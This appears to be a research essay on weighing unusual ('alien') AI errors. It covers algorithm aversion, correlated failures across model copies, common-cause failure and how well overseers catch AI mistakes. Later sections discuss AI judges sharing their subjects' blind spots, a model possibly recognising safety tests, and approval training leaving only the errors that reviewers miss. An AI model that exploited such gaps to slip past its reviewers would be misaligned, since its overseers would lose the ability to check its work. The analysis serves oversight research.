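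Koopman and Widen note that controllability is a problem for vehicles with no driver. One solution would be to treat every fault as uncontrollable, which would set every catch rate in the formula to zero. Alien and humanlike errors of the same severity would then count equally again. But that isn't quite right, because other road users also prevent crashes. They may be quicker to avoid a car that drifts out of its lane, as a tired driver's might, than one that stops suddenly for no visible reason.

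A well-known objection to multiplying ratings is that the product has no clear meaning, because a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues discuss the problems that Bowles raised in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). Very different failures can get the same score. A failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for probability and 6 for detection scores 60, and so does one rated 2, 5 and 6. The same small change can also affect equal scores differently. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8, but adding one point of severity raises the first score by 64 and the second by only 24.

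*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) recommends writing the three ratings side by side as a code and sorting by severity first. A reader objected that 811 would then rank above 799, even though a failure coded 799 is almost as severe, happens all the time and is nearly impossible to detect. Another solution is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of ratings. According to *FMEA RPN calculator*, a page from the software vendor Sensemore, the car industry's AIAG and VDA handbook now uses such a table so that low ratings elsewhere cannot cancel out a high severity.

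The formula for uncaught harm avoids this objection if evaluators use measured quantities, such as errors per 1,000 cases, the share caught, and harm in some common unit. The objection would apply again if an evaluator instead rated each error's strangeness from 1 to 10 and multiplied by that rating.

Even with good numbers, the method only covers failures that somebody has thought of. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse how their hospitals used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. If experienced staff can leave out an error as humanlike as forgetting a dose, a list of an AI system's possible errors will surely have gaps too. The sensible response is to allow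 for unlisted errors, since weighting the listed ones more heavily would not account for the missing ones.

### Do people mind machine errors more?

Even if alien errors did no extra direct harm, the public might react to them more strongly. The best-known evidence is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. Depending on their group, they first saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, the results of their own forecasts, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

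The model was more accurate in all five of the paper's experiments. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the MBA task and 90–97% larger on the airline-passenger task. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. In three of the four experiments that compared the two groups, this was true even of those who had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing the human forecaster's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

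These experiments are weaker evidence about alien errors than they might seem, because the model's errors were not alien. It misjudged how well students would do, as people did, but by less. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore show that people hold ordinary errors against a machine, and evaluators would need different experiments to find out whether alien errors put people off more. Participants may also have reacted badly to the model's errors because they expected too much of it. In the largest experiment, those with no experience of the airline task expected the model to give the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 US states, but it got six right.

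Later work suggests that the aversion is modest on average and may be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis covering 76,142 participants over two decades, puts the average effect at −0.21 standard deviations. This is small enough that if you picked one response to AI and one to the human alternative at random, the response to AI would be less favourable about 56% of the time. The effect was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies, but more negative in transport and public safety. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which tries to explain why some experiments find aversion to AI and others a preference for it. It proposes that people's reactions depend on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human and whether they think the task needs personal treatment.

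Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers define aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts any rejection of an AI system's correct advice as aversion, and reports rates of 45.1% in the general public and 44.4% in a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. But people can reject correct advice simply because they reached a different answer themselves, and the paper acknowledges that its measure is narrow.

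If alien errors do make people abandon a safer system, its benefit is lost. But penalizing those errors could cause the same loss, by leading evaluators to reject the safer system for fear that the public would reject it later. A penalty makes more sense when developers can choose between two equally safe versions, because they can then prefer the one that people will keep using without giving up any safety.

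Otherwise it seems better to try to change how people react to AI errors. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, start from the finding that people judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than an identical human one, and examine whether this depends on which of the two is the conventional way of doing the job. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments, with 1,167 participants, in which people used algorithms more when these carried a "learning" label. That label would be misleading on a model that no longer changes after release. Giving people realistic figures for how often a system fails is more honest, and might also reduce inflated expectations.

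Some people might know all the figures and still object to being hurt by a mistake that no human would make. We shouldn't treat that objection as a bias to correct, but it doesn't justify penalizing such mistakes more heavily for everyone, since other patients would prefer the lower risk. Where individuals can choose, as in much of medicine, a hospital can tell them about these errors and let them decide. Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that informed consent may need to cover strange errors for this reason.

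### Blame and compensation

Another possible reason to give alien errors extra weight is that there may be nobody to blame for them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that people are normally culpable for harm only if they knew what their actions would probably cause. Ignorance doesn't excuse people who neglected to find something out, such as a driver who never has the brakes checked. But on this account, engineers who fail to foresee a strange error have not been negligent, because foreseeing it would take a theory of model failures that nobody has. *The strangest error*, an HLRS blog post responding to their paper, argues that such a theory is impossible because it would amount to solving the philosophical problem of induction.

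This excuses developers less than it might seem to. Engineers can still measure how often a model fails, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs hold them partly responsible for ordinary errors if they do this carelessly. Anyone who knows that strange errors occur also has to allow for them when deciding where to use a model, and is culpable if they conceal the problem from patients. Engineers also don't need a general theory to prevent a particular failure, such as Whisper's invented sentences. Once such a failure is well known, developers can hardly excuse it by saying that no human typist would have made it. The excuse therefore applies to unforeseen errors, and many alien errors soon become foreseeable.

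It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. One company may build a medical model and another may adapt it before a hospital uses it, so each can blame the others. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend looking for ways to compensate victims that don't depend on proving who was at fault, alongside efforts to hold bad actors liable. Many countries already compensate people injured by vaccines this way.

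A no-fault fund deals with this problem much better than a penalty in an evaluation, which pays the victims nothing. If developers and hospitals funded it through a levy that rose and fell with the harm, they would also save money by preventing alien errors or catching more of them. In the earlier example, 3.2 uncaught alien errors per 1,000 patients, at an average payment of $50,000 each, would cost them $160 per patient.

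Limiting the fund to alien errors would probably be a mistake. Liability for negligence depends, roughly, on whether a competent professional would have acted as the defendant did. A patient therefore has a strong claim when a doctor makes an error that no competent doctor would make, but may get nothing when the error is understandable. If the fund covered only alien errors, patients and hospitals would argue over whether a competent doctor might have made the same mistake, which is much the same argument a no-fault scheme is supposed to avoid.

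## What changes when every copy makes the same mistake?

The formula for uncaught harm adds up errors one at a time, which assumes that their timing doesn't matter. This assumption is questionable for AI systems because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same faults.

Suppose 1,000 copies each do one job an hour and fail at 1% of jobs. The average is 10 failures an hour whether or not the copies fail together. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, and most hours bring between 4 and 16 failures. If they always fail together, the standard deviation is about 100. Nothing goes wrong in 99 hours out of 100, and in the other hour all 1,000 copies fail. The general formula is

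$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $p$ is the failure rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two copies' failures. A correlation of 0.1 may look negligible, but it raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 32.

Copies with the same fault don't necessarily fail at the same time. A thousand phones may run the same dog-breed classifier, but their owners point them at different dogs, so the number of mislabelled dogs per hour varies about as much as if each phone ran an unrelated classifier. Failures coincide only when copies meet the same trigger at once, as when several robotaxis enter the same closed road, or when they influence each other, as when cheating spreads between AI agents.

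If every failure costs $100, the expected cost is $1,000 an hour whether the copies fail independently or together. A company with enough savings would have little reason to care which. But suppose a support team can fix up to 20 failures an hour before they do any damage. If the copies fail independently, an average of about 0.003 failures an hour get past the team. If they fail together, 980 get past it once every hundred hours, an average of 9.8 an hour. Expected harm is more than 3,000 times higher at the same error rate, because the team catches only 2% of failures instead of nearly all of them.

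Correlated failures can also help. If a job passes through 1,000 copies in turn, each copy fails 1% of the time, and a single failure ruins the job, independent copies will finish it about 0.004% of the time. Copies that always fail together will finish it 99% of the time. So an evaluator can't tell whether correlated failure is bad without knowing how people will use the copies.

In December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis overwhelmed their support service when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once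 that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

The stalled cars also got in each other's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. A test of how often one car hesitates at one dark signal would not have detected any of these problems.

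### How much is a second opinion worth?

People also run several systems on the same question, hoping that some will correct the others. This works best when their errors are independent. If one estimate has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $N$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/N$. With a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the variance is $\sigma^2[1+(N-1)\rho]/N$. This is what you would get from a smaller number of independent estimates:

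$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

As $N$ grows, the effective number of independent systems approaches $1/\rho$. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, a million systems are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to $10/(1+9\times0.7)$, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% one copy achieved alone, and markets of 40 agents did about as well as markets of five. Mixing two models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which made ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

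Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation between copies to preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. In one 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so anyone using a single copy would still prefer the optimized version. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors more similar than they would be on other tests.

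Some estimates of the effective number count all agreement, including agreement on right answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on software packages and found that the number of votes per package varied about 3.1 times as much as it would with independent voters. Dividing five by 3.1 gives an effective number of about 1.6. But five perfect models would agree on every package and score 1, so a low number on this measure isn't necessarily bad.

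*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at errors. Its rough estimates are a correlation of 0.91 between errors from the same model and 0.59 between errors from different models. At the lower correlation, thirty answers from different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. These estimates may still exaggerate how much the models have in common, because a mistake in the answer key makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

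The effective number also can't tell us how often all the systems fail at once. Suppose systems A, B and C face four equally common kinds of case, and compare two ways in which they might fail:

| Kind of case | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B fail | A, B and C fail |
| 2 | A and C fail | Only A fails |
| 3 | B and C fail | Only B fails |
| 4 | None fails | Only C fails |

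In both patterns, each system fails on half of the cases and each pair fails together on a quarter, just as independent systems would. The correlation is 0 and the effective number is 3. But the three systems never all fail together in the first pattern, while in the second they do on a quarter of the cases.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models studied, from 21 providers, got 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between models predicted 2.3%. Voting could not have got those 17 problems right, because no model had the right answer. With only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few errors in the answer key could also explain part of the gap between the observed and predicted rates.

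### Do different models fail together?

An obvious remedy is to buy models from different companies. This helps, but less than one might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

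In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. They extended error consistency to account for which wrong answers the models favoured and how much probability they gave to each. They then split 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

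Shared mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark it as correct. A model overseer may therefore catch few of the errors that many models share.

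Both studies calculate chance agreement as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen. Real exam questions usually have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest, so even two people answering independently would agree more often than these baselines predict. Many shared errors are probably humanlike too, since Liu and colleagues' models often chose the same wrong options as students. A penalty on alien errors would not apply to these, however many copies made them.

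The evidence from forecasting is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The average correlation was 0.77 with those questions and 0.78 without them. This check would miss a question whose outcome only one or two of the models had seen.

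A bigger problem is that Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. All forecasters share the outcome, so their errors will be correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions that come out yes half the time. The correlation between their errors will be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86, higher than any that Spiro found. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these are a fair comparison only if they come from similar questions and the same definition of error.

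Even if models tend to fail together, some pairs do so less than others, and it would be useful to know which. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how different any two models' writing was by compressing pairs of answers together, because two texts with similar patterns take less space to store together. They corrected this measure for how often each character appeared, then checked how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

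Models that wrote more differently shared fewer failures on all ten, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for capability and differences in meaning. The chance-corrected rate of shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost none of the shared failure. The correlation with writing differences is too weak to predict much about any one pair, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of models chosen for their different writing would make fewer mistakes.

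The developer's name can be a poor guide to which models make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared two Qwen models of different sizes with a Gemma model from another developer. The larger Qwen's errors were more similar to the Gemma model's than to the smaller Qwen's. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) helps explain why switching models has limited benefits. It had three copies of a model interpret a teammate's behaviour in the card game Hanabi. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong on the same case 1.66 times as often as their accuracy and the difficulty of the cases would predict, while copies of GPT-5.4-mini showed no such excess. Using a mix of models would remove the excess, but they would all still struggle with the hard cases.

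A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But part of the reason may be that weaker models outvoted the best one.

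Shared errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. The average applicant gets five interviews no matter how the firms choose. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and if all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for every firm, so not every rejection was an error. But if a model underrates a good applicant, all 20 firms using that model will reject them.

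### Common causes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, because a backup is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the original. They call it common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines as multiple component failures from shared root causes. The simplest model uses a beta factor, $\beta$, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause and also disable every similar component.

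Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails 1% of the time when needed. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail one time in 10,000. If 10% of each pump's failures have a common cause, the chance that both fail is

$$\beta Q + [(1-\beta)Q]^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.0011$$

where $Q$ is the failure rate of one pump. This is about 11 times the independent figure. A third identical pump would only bring it down to about 0.0010, because the common cause would disable that one as well.

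The beta factor ignores partial failures, such as the failure of two pumps out of three. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore uses a model with more parameters, called alpha factors, which analysts can estimate directly from failure records. For example, if 95 of 100 failures in groups of three pumps affected one pump, three affected two and two affected all three, the alpha factors would be 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. But the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) says the beta factor may still be useful when data are limited, as they usually are for new AI systems.

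The NRC's handbook also describes a case in which using different kinds of equipment did not prevent a shared failure. In 1998, both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant failed because of problems with their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. Models from different companies may likewise share training data or receive the same misleading document.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to AI reviewers. It estimates that when reviewers from seven vendors each miss 10% of faults, up to 4.6% of all faults may escape all of them, for a beta factor of about 0.46. The international standard IEC 61508 gives an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. The estimate for AI reviewers assumes that a fault with a common cause always escapes every reviewer, and 4.6% is the highest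 figure consistent with the data, so the true gap from the standard's range may be smaller.

The component that combines the agents' answers can fail too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that if a program that counts three agents' votes fails 0.5% of the time, adding agents cannot bring the whole system's failure rate below 0.5%. A human reviewer could handle cases where the agents disagree, but would not see those where they all make the same mistake.

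Backups are still useful, but their failures may not be independent. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program independently, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They accepted 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

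Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million fell by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. Voting would have helped more if the programs had failed independently. The human programmers' results also suggest that evaluators should compare correlated AI failures with those of real human teams, whose failures aren't independent either.

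### One fault, one repair

Shared faults have an advantage: developers can find them sooner and fix them everywhere at once. If a fault causes one failure in every 10,000 hours of use, someone with a single copy could run it for over a year without seeing the problem, while a fleet of 1,000 copies will run into it about every ten hours. If the developer needs a week to notice the fault and repair every copy, there will be about 17 failures in total. If the 1,000 systems each had a different fault instead, and each fault could be fixed only after it had caused a failure, there would be at least 1,000 failures before all the faults were gone.

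Identical copies can have a lower average error rate in the long run, even if they fail together more often, because a fix for one copy's mistake can be applied to all of them. Human workers have no equivalent, since other drivers don't automatically learn what one driver learns from a crash.

The advantage depends on detecting the fault quickly. If the developer takes a year to notice it, the fleet will have failed about 876 times, and most of the benefit will be gone. A robotaxi that blocks a junction attracts attention within minutes, but a hiring model that underrates good applicants could go unnoticed for years, since each rejection looks like an ordinary decision.

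It also depends on the failures being spread out. If all 1,000 copies meet the trigger in the same hour, they will all fail before anyone can write a patch. Malicious attacks are especially likely to cause this, because the attacker can choose when to strike. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) describes the basic problem as every copy being vulnerable to the same attack, and compares it to the Irish potato famine, when disease destroyed genetically identical crops. CERIAS, an information-security centre at Purdue University, says that a US government push towards a common desktop makes computers easier to maintain day to day but probably more vulnerable to new attacks.

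Learning from a mass failure is acceptable only when people can undo the damage. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo announced an update that would give its whole fleet more information about power cuts, so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. The city had suffered a bad evening of traffic, and the update may well prevent another, though only another large outage will show whether it works. That approach would be reckless for a nuclear reactor. The NRC warns that hidden design defects can make identical digital systems fail together, and under its draft guidance applicants assess in advance what any common-cause failure they can't prevent would do to the plant.

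Finally, the patch has to work, because it goes to every copy and a bad one creates a new shared fault, possibly worse than the old one. Developers can reduce this risk by updating a few copies first. If they update 10 of the 1,000 and wait a day, a bad patch can affect only those 10, but the other 990 keep the old fault for another day.

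## Can overseers anticipate and catch unfamiliar errors?

To use the formula for uncaught harm, an evaluator needs to know how many errors overseers will catch. Overseers can limit the damage by anticipating where a system will fail, then checking those cases more carefully or keeping the system away from them. They can also limit it by noticing failures after they happen.

Being good at anticipating errors doesn't make someone good at catching them, or the reverse. Few people would have predicted that a model able to code a working chessboard would fill it with illegal positions, but any chess player can see the problem at a glance. By contrast, most lawyers have heard that chatbots make up cases, but an invented case reads much like a real one until someone looks it up.

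### Predicting where a model will fail

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude about a language model from one of its answers. They call this the human generalisation function. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks.

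They give an example of how generalising can go wrong. Two models can both do arithmetic, and neither can do single-variable calculus, but the second can also do multivariable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees how much it can do may trust it with all three subjects, while using the first only for arithmetic. If each subject supplies 100 questions, the first model answers all 100 of its questions correctly, and the second gets 100 of its 300 wrong.

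Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best for users who would rely on a model they thought had a 50% chance of being right, but worst for users who required a 99% chance. So when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose for them.

But that reversal was small. At the 99% threshold, scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and depended almost entirely on how much people doubted wrong answers. On questions a model got wrong, people put its chance of answering correctly at a little over 60% for every model, and GPT-4's figure was only a point or two above the lowest. These beliefs were also a statistical model's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer, and real users see many.

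More experience with an AI may not help overseers anticipate its unfamiliar errors. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found in 2023 that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

A later experiment is more encouraging. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Failures on simple diagrams should have been more surprising, but people who saw them bid 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who saw failures on complex ones, and the difference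 was not statistically significant.

Anthis and colleagues explain this by distinguishing whether a tool's abilities match what users expect from whether users know what those abilities are. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it does. Participants in the experiment could probably learn "fails on simple diagrams" about as easily as "fails on complex diagrams". The study was designed to detect a difference of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also measured how much people relied on the tool, not whether they could predict its failures.

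Experts can predict some failures from the task alone. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and human experts rated how difficult and feasible each prediction was. The models did better on predictions that the experts rated easier and more feasible, and the experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. This fits Li and colleagues' exam results, in which most models hardly ever failed a question that people found easy.

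But a general sense of difficulty doesn't help much when performance varies within a subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied widely between tasks that used the same dataset. For example, a model might accurately predict from survey answers who has a job but do badly at predicting who will move house. The paper concludes that users should validate a model on the specific task they need it for.

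Overseers can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct. If a model solves 70% of the tasks for which it reports a 90% chance, an overseer can read 90% as 70%. A model that reports 90% for every task is much harder to correct for, because its estimates don't distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail.

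### Why hidden gaps cost more than the average suggests

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out how much users lose by not knowing where an AI is reliable. A "jagged" AI does well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar. Gans compares the range of tasks to a bridge. The pylons are tasks for which the AI has the right answer, and the planks between them sag more the longer the gap.

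Suppose a bridge's gaps alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the gaps gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short gaps and 80% on long ones, so their average gap, weighted by distance, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres, they will wrongly conclude from the engineer's figure that the bridge is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

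The formal model replaces the sag with expected squared error. If a task lies at distance $x$ from one end of a gap of length $X$, the error is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{x(X-x)}{X}$$

This is zero at the pylons, rises to $X/4$ halfway between them, and averages $X/6$ over the gap. Using the AI is worth $1 - \sigma^2/q$ to the user, compared with zero for not using it. The value of $q$ is larger when mistakes matter less or are easier to check.

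With $q = 1$, the AI is worth 0.67 on an average task in a short gap and −0.33 on one in a long gap. A user who can't tell the gaps apart would average −0.13 per task by using the AI on every task, and so should not use it. A user who can tell them apart uses the AI only in the short gaps and gains an average of 0.13 per task, counting the tasks done without it. Since the AI is the same in both cases, the difference comes entirely from knowing where it fails.

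When the pylons are scattered at random, the average task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. The effect can therefore be large, but part of it comes from the engineer's sampling mistake. An evaluator who drew tasks the way users do would get 6.8 metres and estimate the average harm correctly, but still couldn't tell users which tasks to avoid.

Higher average performance can also make up for not knowing where the gaps are. With twice as many pylons, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the walker's average falls to 3.4. The walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer gaps, but can now cross safely without knowing where they are. Gans finds that this knowledge adds less once a model is good enough to use without it.

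The model applies whether or not the gaps are alien. But if an AI struggled where people do, users could guess its gaps from their experience of colleagues. They have to learn alien gaps from scratch, and Gans shows that this is slow when tasks can differ in many ways. Each new version of the AI may also move the gaps. Predictability is therefore a reason to value humanlike errors, but a map of where the AI fails would provide the same benefit and might be easier to produce than an AI that fails as people do.

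### Noticing errors that have already happened

There is some evidence that the most absurd errors are the easiest to notice. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people answers from language models, some correct, some slightly wrong and some badly wrong. Participants rated the correct answers as most accurate and the badly wrong ones as least accurate. Web search results lowered the ratings of both kinds of wrong answer. However, the researchers had told the models to produce these errors, and a badly wrong answer can still be humanlike.

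People's satisfaction with their work is a poor guide to whether they have caught the errors. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave 639 students an AI-written report containing 12 planted errors: four fabricated or misattributed citations, four logical fallacies and four conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. A catch counted only if the student explained what was wrong. The correlation between students' satisfaction and their success at catching errors was practically zero (0.015). Telling people to check also doesn't guarantee that they will. In earlier coursework, the researchers had told some of the students to evaluate AI drafts themselves, but those more inclined to depend on AI handed more of the evaluation back to it.

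When an AI gives advice, its errors can also prevent people from finding the right answer themselves. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games with or without an AI's description and verdict:

| What the AI got wrong | People's accuracy without AI | People's accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the scene | 41.5% | 35.2% |
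| Verdict on the defect | 32.2% | 20.3% |
| Both | 30.6% | 9.8% |

Testers did worst when the description of a scene and the verdict were both wrong, even though they could see the scene for themselves and the false description ought to have warned them. Perhaps one error made the other seem more plausible.

Detection rates from real work are harder to interpret. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who found which errors while a person and several AI agents ran three experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, but might have caught some of the rest if other agents hadn't often found them first. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person often found them by looking at plots and asking whether the results made scientific sense.

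AI checkers can be useful on human work for the same reason. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran one on 60 published AI papers. It flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, or more than four per paper. Presumably the papers' authors and reviewers had overlooked most of these. The checker missed 40% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted.

Some overseers already adjust to the kinds of errors they expect from AI, but they don't agree on what those are. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, 12 of 32 participants changed what they looked for when a label attributed the code to a language model. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and more problems with quality or consistency. Those who trusted it less expected more logical errors, so at least some of the 12 must have been looking for the wrong thing.

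Experience may not correct these expectations, because people only learn about the errors they notice. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how they recognised a language model's false statements. Of those who had encountered any, 58% said poor quality was the main clue. People relying on that clue would miss a polished false statement. Of all participants, 14% weren't sure whether they had ever been affected.

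Even when people can see every error, they may disagree with the evaluator about how much each one matters. In Müller's (2025) *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, participants rated a simulated AI that highlighted pedestrians near railway tracks. Some of the pedestrians it missed were small or partly hidden, and others were in plain sight. The plausibility of the misses affected the ratings, but the pedestrians' position relative to the tracks affected them most, even though Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge this position. Giving weight to position was a mistake if the aim was to grade the detector, but it was a sensible way to judge the danger of the whole system, since missing someone on the tracks can be fatal.

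These experiments show that people miss many AI errors, but not that people miss alien errors more often than humanlike ones. None of them compares catch rates for alien and humanlike errors of equal severity, which an evaluator would need to set a penalty.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-written safety research will be harder to spot than errors in human-written research, partly because reviewers may not look where AI agents go wrong. For example, models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognize a safety test from the style of the agent that wrote it. A human reviewer would be unlikely to check for that.

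In addition, training on human approval mainly removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 80. If training then removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the model makes 28 errors per 1,000 outputs. Reviewers catch only 8 of them, so the catch rate falls from 80% to 29%, and 20 errors still get through. An evaluator who assumed the old catch rate would expect fewer than six to get through.

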